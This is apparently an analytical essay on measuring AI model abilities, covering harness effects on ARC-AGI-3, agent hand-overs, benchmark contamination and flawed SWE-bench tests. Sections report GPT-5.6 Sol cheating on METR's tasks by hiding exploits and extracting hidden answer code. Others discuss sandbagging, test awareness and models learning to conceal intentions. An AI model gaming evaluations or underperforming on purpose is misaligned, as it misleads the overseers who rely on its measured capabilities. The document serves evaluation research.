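| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
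|---|---:|---:|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores are the best in each column and come from different rows. At maximum effort, the scores are 62.7% on one harness and 98.6% on the other, so the harness explains nearly all of the gap between the headline scores. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so the small differences within the right-hand column may be chance.

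The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that the model's maker designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations to fit the context window.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) explains why memory matters so much in these games. The official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again at each move. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in reporting a higher score, but ARC Prize's runs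 of Astra later showed an even bigger gain.

In March, according to The Decoder, ARC Prize explained that it kept its harness plain so that the test would measure the intelligence of the model rather than of the people who build software for a particular task. The Decoder also reported its response to OpenAI's July result, which was that a standard approach without provider-specific settings made comparisons fair. Since September, ARC Prize has reported both scores and treated them as measures of different things. The Standard harness shows how models compare under one interface, and ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features built for it.

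If we draw the boundary where Harding and Sharadin do, these are two scores for one model under different background conditions. The 99.9% is then the better guide to what Astra can do, because the adapter preserves Astra's own work and doesn't tell it how to play. If "the system" includes the harness, the scores belong to two different systems. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* takes this second reading, saying that an assembled system scored 99.9% while the product on sale is a model. It adds that any developer can use the same memory features, so a buyer can assemble that system herself.

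Both descriptions are accurate, and a buyer needs to know which system she will be running. A company whose own software discards the model's reasoning shouldn't expect the performance behind the 99.9%. The average of the twelve scores in the table, about 72%, wouldn't help her either, because it applies to a customer who switches harness and effort level at random.

The rule about fixed features is less helpful here. Before September, ARC Prize's official scores came from one generic harness, so someone who looked only at those scores could have counted the harness as part of each model. ARC Prize then ran Astra on another harness, and by the same rule the harness became background. It is odd that one more test can move the boundary of a model. Harding and Sharadin could reply that the boundary was always a convention, but then it is safer to name the harness with every score.

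Harding and Sharadin also disagree that identical conditions make a comparison fair. The same conditions may hold back one model more than another, so they would compare each model under the conditions that suit it best. ARC Prize's approach makes more sense if part of what it wants to test is whether a model can remember the game through its own notes. Either method is defensible as long as a comparison doesn't mix them. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW, which admits that it printed this comparison too, gives the like-for-like figures as 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol.

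### Whether someone can rig the conditions

If one good set of conditions is enough, an evaluator could choose conditions that do the model's task for it, such as a prompt that already contains the correct total. Harding and Sharadin reply that their "if" clause excludes such cases. The best explanation of the agent's output is that it repeats a number from the prompt, since it would enter the same number even if someone swapped the invoice. Step 4 therefore discards the output. They accept that excluding such cases takes some work in practice, especially if the model may have memorised the answers and its developer keeps the training data private.

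Requiring success across the task's queries blocks another kind of rigging. In a test that The Decoder described in March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game with a hand-built harness, but 0% on an unfamiliar game. If the task is to play unfamiliar games, one harness has to work across them, and this one didn't. According to Noqta, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet similarly rules out harnesses made to solve the benchmark but allows general settings that are open to every user.

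Other results are harder to attribute to the model alone. Strands Agents says its open-source harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from an official 30.16% to 99.95%, though the higher figure is the developer's own. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness that let it run code, and Astra wrote its own maze solvers and planning programs. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. That label is sensible, but when the model wrote the tools itself, much of the performance is surely the model's own.

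Harding and Sharadin's reply is weaker when the conditions really help the model but hardly anyone would find them. For example, a ten-page prompt might explain where each of a company's suppliers prints the total on its invoices. The agent still has to read the invoice, and its entry would change if the invoice did, so its output is directed at the task. If the agent succeeds 95% of the time with this prompt, the conditional analysis counts it as able to enter these totals. A company without the prompt, or without anyone who could write it, will get a much lower success rate.

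An evaluator who searches for the best conditions can also overestimate the agent's reliability. Suppose she tries ten prompts on 20 invoices each, and the agent's true success rate is 55% under all of them. If the results are independent, there is a 43% chance that at least one prompt will score 75% or more by luck. She can guard against this by retesting the highest-scoring prompt on invoices she didn't use to choose it.

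## When a system counts as aiming at the outcome

The requirement that a system aims at the outcome determines the denominator of its success rate. The invoice agent entered 855 correct totals, which is 85.5% of the 1,000 invoices the company sent it but 89.1% of the 960 it attempted. It passed the other 40, which were handwritten, to a person.

### Three ways to count a hand-over

The company could leave the 40 hand-overs out, as the success view and the conditional analysis both do. It could count them as failures, because it wanted 1,000 entries and 40 are missing. Or it could count them as correct behaviour, which is how Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) treat justified abstention in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. They would count it as a success if a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported, and abstains or passes the case to a person instead of inventing an answer.

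| How the 40 hand-overs count | All invoices | Handwritten invoices |
|---|---:|---:|
| As failures | 855/1,000 = 85.5% | 30/100 = 30% |
| Not at all | 855/960 = 89.1% | 30/60 = 50% |
| As correct behaviour | 895/1,000 = 89.5% | 70/100 = 70% |

The choice changes the rate by only four points over the whole batch, but it changes the rate on handwritten invoices from 30% to 70%. Two managers could therefore agree on every entry and still disagree about whether the agent is good with handwriting.

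These rates measure different things. The 50% is how often the agent is right when it enters a handwritten total. The 30% is the share of handwritten invoices whose totals nobody else has to enter or correct. The 70% is the success rate for a broader task, entering the right total or passing the invoice on. Pan and colleagues have a broader task in mind, since they think the intended function of an autonomous system should include more than a correct output. They don't really contradict the philosophers who would leave the hand-overs out, because they have changed the outcome the system is supposed to aim at.

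Someone also has to check that the hand-overs were justified. Suppose a clerk finds that 25 of the 40 invoices handed over were legible. If only the other 15 count as correct behaviour, the rate on handwritten invoices falls from 70% to 45%. Without such a check, an agent that handed over all 1,000 invoices would score 100%. Pan and colleagues want tests to record whether an agent abstained when appropriate, and they list escalating too late among the ways an agent can fail.

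The company can avoid much of the confusion by publishing both the share of invoices the agent attempted and its success rate. Multiplying the two gives the success rate per request, which is 85.5% (96% × 89.1%) for the whole batch and 30% (60% × 50%) for the handwritten invoices.

### A behavioural test for trying

The invoice agent's attempts are easy to count because it either enters a total or passes the invoice on. With other outputs, it may be unclear what the model was doing. Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioural test, which they illustrate with the question "What is 23 + 34?" Suppose a model answers 57, and an evaluator wants to know whether it was adding.

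1. She changes something that matters to the sum, such as replacing 23 with 24. If the model was adding, its answer should change.
2. She changes something that doesn't matter, such as asking for "the sum of 23 and 34". If the model was adding, its answer should stay the same.

If the model meets both conditions, its output counts as directed at adding, even if the answer is wrong. For example, a model that answers 56 to both wordings, and 57 when 24 replaces 23, meets both, and the evaluator records a failed attempt.

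The model in the earlier example, which a user told to answer 57 whatever the question, fails the first condition. If the user instead told it to output a random number between 50 and 60, its answer would usually change when the numbers in the question change, but also when only the wording does. It could still pass by luck. If it picks evenly among the eleven whole numbers from 50 to 60, it has a one in eleven chance of repeating its answer after one rewording, and a one in 1,331 chance of repeating it after each of three.

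The evaluator can also test a rival explanation. If she suspects that the model is repeating a number from the instruction, she can change that number from 57 to 61 and see whether the answer changes to match. Harding and Sharadin hold that one explanation of an output is better than another if it better predicts what the model will do when circumstances change. They consider only changes that the model could meet in use. An evaluator testing the invoice agent might alter the printed total and then the typeface, but she needn't translate the invoices into Finnish if the company only receives English ones.

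Harding and Sharadin offer the test as one way to apply their definition, and they expect it to be inadequate in some cases. They acknowledge that it uses only inputs and outputs, so it can't distinguish two abilities that always produce the same outputs. Understanding a sentence and being sensitive to which words tend to occur together may be such a pair. In some tasks, such as translation, any change to the input may matter, so the evaluator has nothing irrelevant to vary. It can also be unclear how much rewording would show that a model isn't repeating memorised text. Behaviour alone never fully determines which explanation is best, and models are more opaque than people, so evaluators may have to examine a model's internal workings.

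Chance errors cause a further difficulty. Suppose a model tries to add in all 100 questions and gets 80 right. Of its 20 mistakes, 15 are random slips that come out differently when the evaluator rewords the question. If she applies the second condition strictly, she has to discard those 15 answers as non-attempts. The success rate then rises from 80% to 80/85, or 94%, because she has removed only failures.

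The definition behind the test is less strict, because the best explanation of a wrong answer may still be that the system adds but occasionally slips. To apply the definition, she should run each version of a question several times and look at the pattern across many questions before discarding anything.

### The cheating of GPT-5.6 Sol

When METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how it treated doubtful attempts. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consisted of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a full day.

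Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model that METR had run with its standard agent software. METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In some runs, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the tests that would decide its score. In another task, it extracted hidden source code describing the expected answer.

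METR normally counts such runs as failures, which gave Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). The denominator then includes every run in which the evaluators set the task, whatever the model did. This fits the proportional account if we say that Sol was aiming to solve the task and used a method the rules forbid.

Discarding the runs raised the estimate to 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work. Under the conditional analysis, the runs should be discarded if the best explanation of their outputs is that Sol was trying to pass the tests without writing the software.

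Counting the runs in which Sol cheated as successes gave a figure of more than 270 hours. Counting them this way makes sense only if the outcome is a passing score by any means, in which case Sol was aiming at the outcome when it cheated, and achieved it.

The behavioural test could help decide between these descriptions. In the task with the hidden source code, an evaluator could change the expected answer in that code without changing the task. If Sol's submission changed to match, Sol was copying the expected answer from the code.

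METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement, because the result depends too heavily on how evaluators detect and treat cheating. Discarding the runs with cheating left no data for several long tasks, which are among the most informative, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which the test is reliable. The treatment of cheating also affects how Sol compares with other models. Transformer notes that 11.3 hours puts it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, but 71 hours would be about six times the Opus figure.

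METR based its overall judgement on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that Sol wasn't significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks. OpenAI had to approve the published report, but METR says this didn't change any of its conclusions.

The 11.3-hour figure is the most useful one for somebody who wants to hand work to the model, because a user who asks for a program and gets an exploit doesn't have the program. It probably underestimates what Sol could do within the rules, since Sol might have solved some of the tasks on which it cheated honestly. The 71-hour figure, which discards the runs where Sol cheated, corrects for this only if those tasks were no harder than similar tasks that it attempted properly. If Sol cheated mainly when it was stuck, discarding those runs removed tasks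 that it would have failed, and 71 hours is too high. The best remedy would be to close the loopholes and run the tasks again.

Different instructions might also have reduced cheating, since METR believes a task's prompts and exact wording can affect how often a model cheats. The number of honest attempts therefore depends on background conditions, just as the success rate does.

### Refusals and deliberate failure

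In the earlier example of safety training, the model's success rate among attempts stayed at 80%, but its success rate per request fell from 80% to 4%. The 4% is a better estimate of how often such requests succeed when people make them in the ordinary way. The 80% is more relevant to an attacker who has found a prompt that gets past the refusals.

Zou and colleagues (2023), whose work Harding and Sharadin discuss, studied prompts designed to defeat safety training. They counted a test case as successful if the model made a reasonable attempt at the harmful request, and they allowed that a person might have to judge whether a response was really a refusal or an evasion. The resulting score measures how often the model attempts the request, so it would include instructions for an explosive that wouldn't explode. Vague instructions are harder to classify, because the model may be evading the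 request or may not know any better.

Evaluators can change how often a model attempts a task without making the model any better at it. According to Harding and Sharadin, putting worked examples in a prompt helps partly by showing the model which task to attempt. They think that getting it to write out its reasoning first, by contrast, makes an attempt more likely to succeed. An evaluator whose scores rise after she adds examples should therefore check whether the model is succeeding more often when it tries or just trying more often.

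Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, is harder to deal with than refusal because it looks like an ordinary failed attempt. Suppose a model could solve 90 of 100 tasks but deliberately fails 40, chosen without regard to difficulty. It could have solved 36 of those 40, so it scores 54%. An evaluator who could identify all 40 and leave them out would get 54/60, the true rate of 90%. But if the model could have solved all 40, leaving them out would give 50/60, or 83%, so even perfect detection wouldn't recover the true rate.

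The behavioural test can miss this. A model might work out each sum and then add one. It would answer 58 to "What is 23 + 34?", 59 when 24 replaces 23, and 58 again when the question is reworded. It would meet both conditions, so the evaluator would record an honest but failed attempt at addition. Harding and Sharadin could reply that "adding one too many" is a better explanation, since it predicts every wrong answer exactly. They would be right, but only because the errors are so regular. A model that spoiled its answers in a different way each time would be hard to tell from one that was bad at arithmetic.

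Evaluators therefore need other kinds of evidence. They can remove any sign that the model is being tested and see whether its score rises. They can also train it a little further on the task. Harding and Sharadin allow that if very little extra training makes a model succeed, that is indirect evidence that it already had the ability.

A third source of evidence is the model's reasoning. OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's raw chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a problem before answering. METR observed that Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. Sol's cheating raised its scores, but a model that can recognise a test could also use that knowledge to lower its scores.

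This evidence is useful only while the model's reasoning shows what it is trying to do. METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the chain of thought, because such training could push a model to conceal its intentions. METR found Sol's fairly open misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because OpenAI had detected and reported it. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since those models may have learned to evade detection. It adds that ordinary tests before release can't rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

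### Whether a model can aim at anything

Some readers will object that a language model has no intentions, so it can't aim at an outcome or fail to aim at one. Philosophers still debate whether language models have intentions. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein divide the question into whether language models represent the world internally and whether they have stable dispositions to act.

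They think the evidence for internal representation is quite strong. One of their examples is a study by Li and colleagues (2023), who trained a language model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Li and colleagues then trained a separate program to read the model's internal activity, and it could tell whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank with an error rate of 1.7%. The model had built up information about the board even though its training data included only the moves.

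Intentions also require dispositions to act, and Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence that models have these inconclusive. For them, the crucial question is whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. Models' behavior in games suggests that the outputs might be, but doesn't settle the question. Cappelen and Dever (2025) are more confident, arguing that language models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions.

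An evaluator can count attempts before this debate is settled, because Harding and Sharadin's account doesn't depend on whether models are agents. We can explain an entry of £418 as aimed at recording an invoice total without assuming that the system has a plan for the rest of the day.

Jaster avoids intentions in a different way. She extends the success view to abilities that people exercise without intending to, such as hearing, digesting or reading a street sign at a glance. She replaces the intention with a trigger, which has to be something that the behaviour is a successful response to. For example, a person can hear if she hears in enough of the relevant situations where there is a sound. What counts as success depends on some end or purpose, which needn't belong to the thing with the ability. A toaster has the ability to toast bread because its designers made it for that.

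If we treat the invoice agent like a toaster, the obvious trigger is the arrival of an invoice. There were 1,000 invoices, so the 40 hand-overs go back into the denominator and the success rate is 85.5%. We would count an untoasted slice as a failure without asking whether the toaster had been trying. Someone who denies that models aim at anything can therefore still use success rates, but she loses the main reason for leaving out the hand-overs. She could justify leaving them out by choosing a narrower trigger, such as the arrival of a legible invoice. Or she could say that the purpose is an accurate ledger, so handing over an illegible invoice counts as a success.

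Jaster admits that she has no full account of when such behaviour counts as a success. For language models, the explanatory test seems better than the trigger, because a refusal and a bad answer have different causes, and an evaluator will usually want to know which one the model gave.

### A system that never tries

If a model refuses every request of some kind, its success rate on those requests is zero divided by zero, as it is for the person whose fear keeps her from ever intending to touch a spider. Under the general rule that Jaster calls the existential requirement, an agent has an ability only if the agent intends to exercise it in at least one relevant possible situation.

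She compares two people who can't raise an arm. One is wearing a straitjacket, so he can intend to raise it but always fails, and his success rate is zero. The other is in a coma and can't form the intention, so he has no success rate. Similarly, a model that attempts 100 proofs and gets them all wrong scores 0/100, while a model that refuses 100 requests for malware scores 0/0. The evaluator should record the malware result as "no attempts" rather than 0%, because the refusals don't show how good the code would be if someone got the model to write it.

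The conditional analysis has more trouble here, as the case of perfect refusal training showed. Harding and Sharadin are themselves unsure whether "it would succeed if it tried" is definitely true or false of a model that never tries, given their minimal notion of trying.

The success view gives a clear answer once we decide what to hold fixed. Jaster points out that coma patients keep many of their abilities if we set the coma aside. If we hold a model's refusal training fixed and no prompt can get past it, the model can't write malware. This may be the right way to describe a model that people can use only through its developer's website. If the developer has published the parameters, anyone with the skill can train the model further, and Harding and Sharadin note that even harmless further training easily undoes this kind of safety training. On their account the result is strictly a new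 model, but a regulator deciding whether to allow publication should still count further training among the relevant situations.

### Succeeding by aiming at something else

Some abilities disappear when a person tries to use them. In one of Jaster's examples, Frieda walks casually until she intends to, and then becomes self-conscious and stiff. In another, Peter can play the middle part of "Pour Élise" without a mistake only when he plays the whole piece from the beginning. Neither succeeds often enough in situations where they intend to do that specific thing, so the basic success view wrongly implies that they can't do it.

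Jaster replies by distinguishing a stronger sense of ability from a weaker one. An agent has an ability in the stronger sense if she can do something at will or on request, which is usually what we want to know. She has it in the weaker sense if she does the thing reliably when she intends something else, as long as doing it then counts as a success. Frieda can walk casually in the weaker sense because she does so when she simply intends to walk.

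A model could easily have an ability that it shows only when asked in a certain way. For example, an agent might often misread an invoice's total when a user asks only for the total, but get it right when she asks for a line-by-line copy of the whole invoice. This agent can't reliably read totals on request. Its ability is still useful to a company that knows to ask for the full copy and take the total from it.

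Jaster treats ignorance separately. Klaus can play a C minor chord whenever he likes, but he knows it only as "the cool chord" and thinks "C minor" is the name of a different one. If someone asks him for C minor, he plays the wrong chord, but only because he has the name wrong. Similarly, an agent might enter the correct figure when the prompt asks for the "total" and the wrong one when it asks for the "gross amount payable". An evaluator who used only the unfamiliar term would underestimate the agent, and she could find this out by changing the wording.

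### Attempting only the easy cases

An agent can raise its success rate by attempting only the tasks it finds easy, as in the earlier case of attempting only the ten most legible invoices. Publishing the share of tasks it attempted makes this visible. If two agents choose different invoices, a buyer can also compare them on the invoices both attempted.

To find out how much the agent's choices help, the company could tell it to enter a total for all 40 invoices it handed over. Suppose it gets six right. Its rate on all 100 handwritten invoices would then be 36%, well below the 50% it achieved when it could choose which ones to enter. Handing over those 40 invoices spared the company 34 wrong entries.

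Suppose instead that the agent gets 20 of the 40 right. That is the same 50% as on the invoices it chose to attempt, so its choices didn't favour the ones it could read. The 50% would then be a fair estimate for handwritten invoices in general, but the company would have no reason to treat a hand-over as a sign that an invoice was difficult. However, the instruction to enter every total changes the background conditions, so the company should check that it doesn't make the agent less accurate on the other 60.

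## What counts as a success

Once an evaluator has decided which outputs count as attempts, she has to decide which attempts succeeded. Some philosophers deny that doing something always shows that one was able to do it, because people sometimes succeed by luck. On their view, the fact that the invoice agent entered 30 handwritten totals correctly doesn't prove that it was able to enter those 30.

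### Whether doing it once shows that one can

In *Chance, Ability, and Control*, Mandelkern (2023) uses the name Success for the principle that if someone tries to do something and does it, she is able to do it. The principle explains why it sounds incoherent to say, "Susie might try to hit the bull's eye and succeed, but she can't hit it." Its opponents think ability requires control. If Susie is a small child who throws wildly and hits the bull's eye once in a thousand throws, they would say she isn't able to hit it, even on the throw that hits.

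Kenny supported the opponents with a case about a pack of cards. In Mandelkern's version, Alice will draw a card at random from a shuffled pack, and she needs a heart or a club to win, so she is trying to draw a red card and also trying to draw a black one. Kenny would say that she can't draw a red card, because she has no control over the colour, and that she can't draw a black card for the same reason. But she will certainly draw one or the other. Whichever colour comes up, she will have tried to draw it and succeeded, so Success implies that she was able to, which contradicts Kenny's view.

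Boylan (2019), in *Abilities and Success*, tries to keep what is attractive in each view. He thinks that saying someone can do something means, roughly, that she has an available action and will do the thing if she takes that action. Before the draw, none of Alice's actions settles which colour she will get, so it is indeterminate whether she can draw a red card, and Success fails. After she has drawn one, though, it is true that she was able to. Boylan also keeps the principle that if she can't draw a red card, she won't.

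Mandelkern (2024), in *Ability vs. control*, defends Success by asking about probabilities. The natural answer to "What is the chance that Susie will be able to hit the bull's eye on her next throw?" is one in a thousand. If ability required control, the answer should be zero, since she has no chance of hitting it in a controlled way. A sceptic might suspect that people who give this answer are only reporting the chance that she will hit it. Mandelkern replies with an example in which a coach is choosing one of five players to take a free throw. One of them, Ginger, makes 10% of her shots. The chance that Ginger can make this one seems to be 10%, but if the coach is equally likely to pick each player, the chance that she will make it is only 2%.

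Some intuitions also count against Success. Santorio, in *Ability Modals as Causal Modals*, points out that Success, if valid, would make it a logical truth that Maria is able to hit the target if she hits it by sheer luck. That doesn't sound like a logical truth, though Mandelkern is inclined to think it is one.

Suppose a language model, on its only run, proves a previously unproved theorem. According to Success, the model was able to prove the theorem on that run. Someone who thinks ability requires control will first ask whether the proof was a fluke. On Boylan's view, if the model's sampling left the result open, it was indeterminate before the run whether the model could prove the theorem, but after the run it is true that the model was able to.

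None of these views implies that the model can prove theorems reliably. Mandelkern limits the dispute to specific abilities, such as hitting the bull's eye at 3 pm today, and thinks everyone agrees that one success doesn't establish a general ability. Reliability is a general ability, so an evaluator doesn't need to settle the dispute. She may not need reliability either if the task is to prove a theorem, because a correct proof stays correct even if the model can never produce another. She does need it for bookkeeping, where the model has to get the totals right every month.

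### Luck, memory and shortcuts

A proof several pages long is very unlikely to be correct by chance, but the model may have seen it in its training data. The invoice agent could also enter a correct total without reading the invoice properly, whether by luck, from memory, or through a shortcut that happens to give the right figure, such as entering the last number on the page.

An evaluator can tell these apart by changing what she tests the agent on.

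| How the agent gets its answer | Same invoice, run again | New invoice, total at the bottom | New invoice, total at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses between two figures | Right half the time | Right half the time | Right half the time |
| Remembers the answer | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Enters the last number | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Finds and reads the total | Right | Right | Right |

Luck is the easiest to detect, because an agent that guesses between two figures has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten invoices right in a row. Running the same invoice again doesn't show whether the agent remembered the answer, and new invoices don't reveal the shortcut unless some of them have the total in an unusual place.

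*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) found a shortcut of this kind in models that judged whether one sentence implies another. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge." A model could answer "yes" based on the grammar, or only because every word of the second sentence appears in the first. A model that used this shortcut would also answer "yes" if the first sentence were "The actor was paid by the judge", when the correct answer is "no".

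The training data did little to make the models learn the grammar. McCoy and colleagues trained them on MNLI, the standard collection of sentence pairs. The word-matching shortcut gives the right answer for 2,158 of its training pairs and the wrong one for 261, so a model that always answered "yes" to such pairs would be right 89% of the time. It could also get 133 of the 261 exceptions right by learning a second shortcut, because in those pairs only the first sentence contains a negation such as "not".

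McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS around this shortcut and two narrower versions of it. For each, they wrote five sentence templates where the shortcut gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 examples from each template. They tested four models, including BERT, which was then among the best. All four had scored well on MNLI's test questions. On HANS, they were almost always right when the shortcut gave the right answer, but when it didn't, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, although guessing would have given 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

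A score far below chance is more informative than a score of 50%, because it suggests that a model is consistently following the wrong rule. The models may have been able to learn the right one, since adding examples like those in HANS to the training data made the failures less severe. The study shows how a model can score well on new test questions without doing the task they were meant to test. It doesn't show that today's systems use the same shortcuts, because the models it tested are tiny by current standards.

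### Remembered answers

Memorization is a bigger concern for recent language models, because they train on so much of the internet. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) turned 25 famous logic puzzles into 149 altered versions that needed the same kind of reasoning but had different details and solutions. Eleven leading models solved the originals almost perfectly but did significantly worse than people on the altered versions. The models often gave the famous puzzle's solution even though it no longer fitted.

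Another way to test whether models have memorised maths problems is to delete the question. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) describes a test in which models read problems without the sentence saying what to work out. They still gave the expected answer 20–40% of the time, with GPT-4o, now an old model, at 36.61%. The models could have guessed some of the missing questions, since a problem about buying apples usually asks what they cost. But some of the correct answers came with exactly the same reasoning the model gave for the full problem, which is harder to explain without memorisation.

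A gentler check is to reword a question while keeping its content. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports this check on 100 questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. Across six models, accuracy fell most in law and ethics, where the questions were also especially widespread online. Each subject had only about 17 questions, so this result is only suggestive.

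These checks assume that a model which has memorised some answers will do no better on questions it hasn't seen. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found that this can be false. They studied "semantic duplicates", training examples that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. In the published training data for the Olmo 3 model, they found semantic duplicates for 76% of the problems in the programming benchmark CodeForces and for every problem in another, MBPP. The usual filters for removing test questions from training data missed nearly all of these duplicates, and the best single filter caught only 6.5% of the CodeForces ones.

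Spiesberger and colleagues then trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in a reasoning benchmark called MuSR. Its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on those questions and by about as much on the half left out of this added training. When they mixed in duplicates at a realistic rate of 4 per 10,000 training examples, accuracy on the left-out questions still rose by 10 to 11 points.

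The model seems to have learned something about how MuSR questions work rather than become better at reasoning in general, because it mostly didn't improve on similar benchmarks. That evidence is weaker for MuSR, because the similar benchmark was so hard that Olmo 3 scored 28% on it, when guessing would give about 24%. Still, an evaluator who holds back some questions from a benchmark can't assume that those questions are unfamiliar enough to the model.

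### When the marking is wrong

So far, we have assumed that the evaluator can recognise a correct answer. If she can't, the success rate she measures may be too high or too low.

In the ledger example, 855 of the agent's 960 entries were correct, or 89.1%. Suppose the company checks them with a program that rejects 95 correct entries because the agent typed "£418" instead of the required "418.00". The recorded rate is then 760/960, or 79.2%. Another program compares only the whole pounds and so accepts 21 of the 105 wrong entries, which gives 876/960, or 91.3%. A third could wrongly reject 21 entries and wrongly accept 21 others, and the recorded rate would be correct despite 42 errors in the checking. A recorded rate that matches the true rate therefore doesn't show that the success condition is sound.

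SWE-bench Verified, for years one of the main tests of programming ability, had faults of both kinds. It contains 500 problems from open-source software projects. The model receives a description of a bug and the project's code, and it succeeds if its fix passes tests it can't see. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 of these problems. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and the audit found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4% of them.

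That is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. The 59.4% rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI selected the 138 problems for its model o3's failure to solve them consistently in 64 runs, and problems with faulty tests are more likely to be in that group. The true share could be higher than 16.4%, since the audit didn't cover the other 362 problems. The selection would also tend to miss tests that are too easy to pass, because o3 would have passed those consistently.

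In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. One test required a function named `get_annotation`, so a repair that worked but used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. In one problem, the original programmers had fixed three faults at once and the tests covered all three, but the model received a description of only one.

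OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned about the setting from the software's release notes. When OpenAI used another model to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for this, all three reproduced the original repair or exact details of the problem for certain tasks.

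The two faults make each other worse, because a good programmer fails an unfair test while a model that remembers the answer passes it. A programmer who solved all 418 remaining problems and failed the 82 flawed ones would score 83.6%. A model with the same skill that also passed 31 of the flawed problems from memory would score 89.8%.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision that 200 were broken. Engineers reviewed them separately and judged 249 broken. These are 27.4% and 34.1% of all the public tasks, so they should be compared with the 16.4% for SWE-bench Verified, not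 the 59.4%. The SWE-bench Pro percentages may be too low, since neither review covered the tasks that the filter passed.

Some of the broken tasks had tests that an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. By then, the best model had passed 80.3% of the benchmark, or 587 tasks. If the engineers were right that only 482 tasks were sound, that model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Weak tests could explain at most 69 of those. For the rest, either the model guessed or knew requirements that the description left out, or the engineers were too strict.

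Outsiders had also found problems. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes one person's audit of the full set, which found 15–24% of tasks unsolvable because they were ambiguous or their tests were too narrow. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

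### Whether success has to come from competence

Suppose an agent always enters the last number on the page as the invoice total, and the total is the last number on 96% of a company's invoices. The agent is correct 96% of the time, but it seems wrong to say that it can read totals. Better marking wouldn't reveal the problem, because those entries really are correct. One remedy is to add a clause to the proportional account, so that a success counts only if it is due to the system's competence.

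The alternative is to widen the class of situations. If we include enough invoices with the total in another place, the agent's success rate falls without any new clause. A few aren't enough, since the shortcut already fails on 4% of the company's own invoices and the agent still scores 96%. If such invoices made up half the class, as the corresponding sentences do in HANS, the agent would score 50%.

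A case from Santorio, which Mandelkern discusses, seems to favour the extra clause. Ben is a mediocre darts player, but his friend Camille is a magician who will steer his next dart into the target. Ben can't miss, but it sounds wrong to say he is able to hit the target. A success rate of 100% apparently isn't enough if someone else is responsible for it.

Santorio's account includes something like a competence clause. He holds that saying someone is able to do something presupposes that whenever she does it, some state of hers is causally sufficient for it, meaning that the state guarantees the result in suitable background circumstances. An expert's intention to throw guarantees a hit as long as nobody pushes her and there is no sudden gust of wind, while a beginner's intention doesn't. Santorio wants the account to cover sentences such as "Steel is able to withstand a pressure of 100 tons",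 so it doesn't require agency and could apply to a model without anyone having to decide whether the model has intentions.

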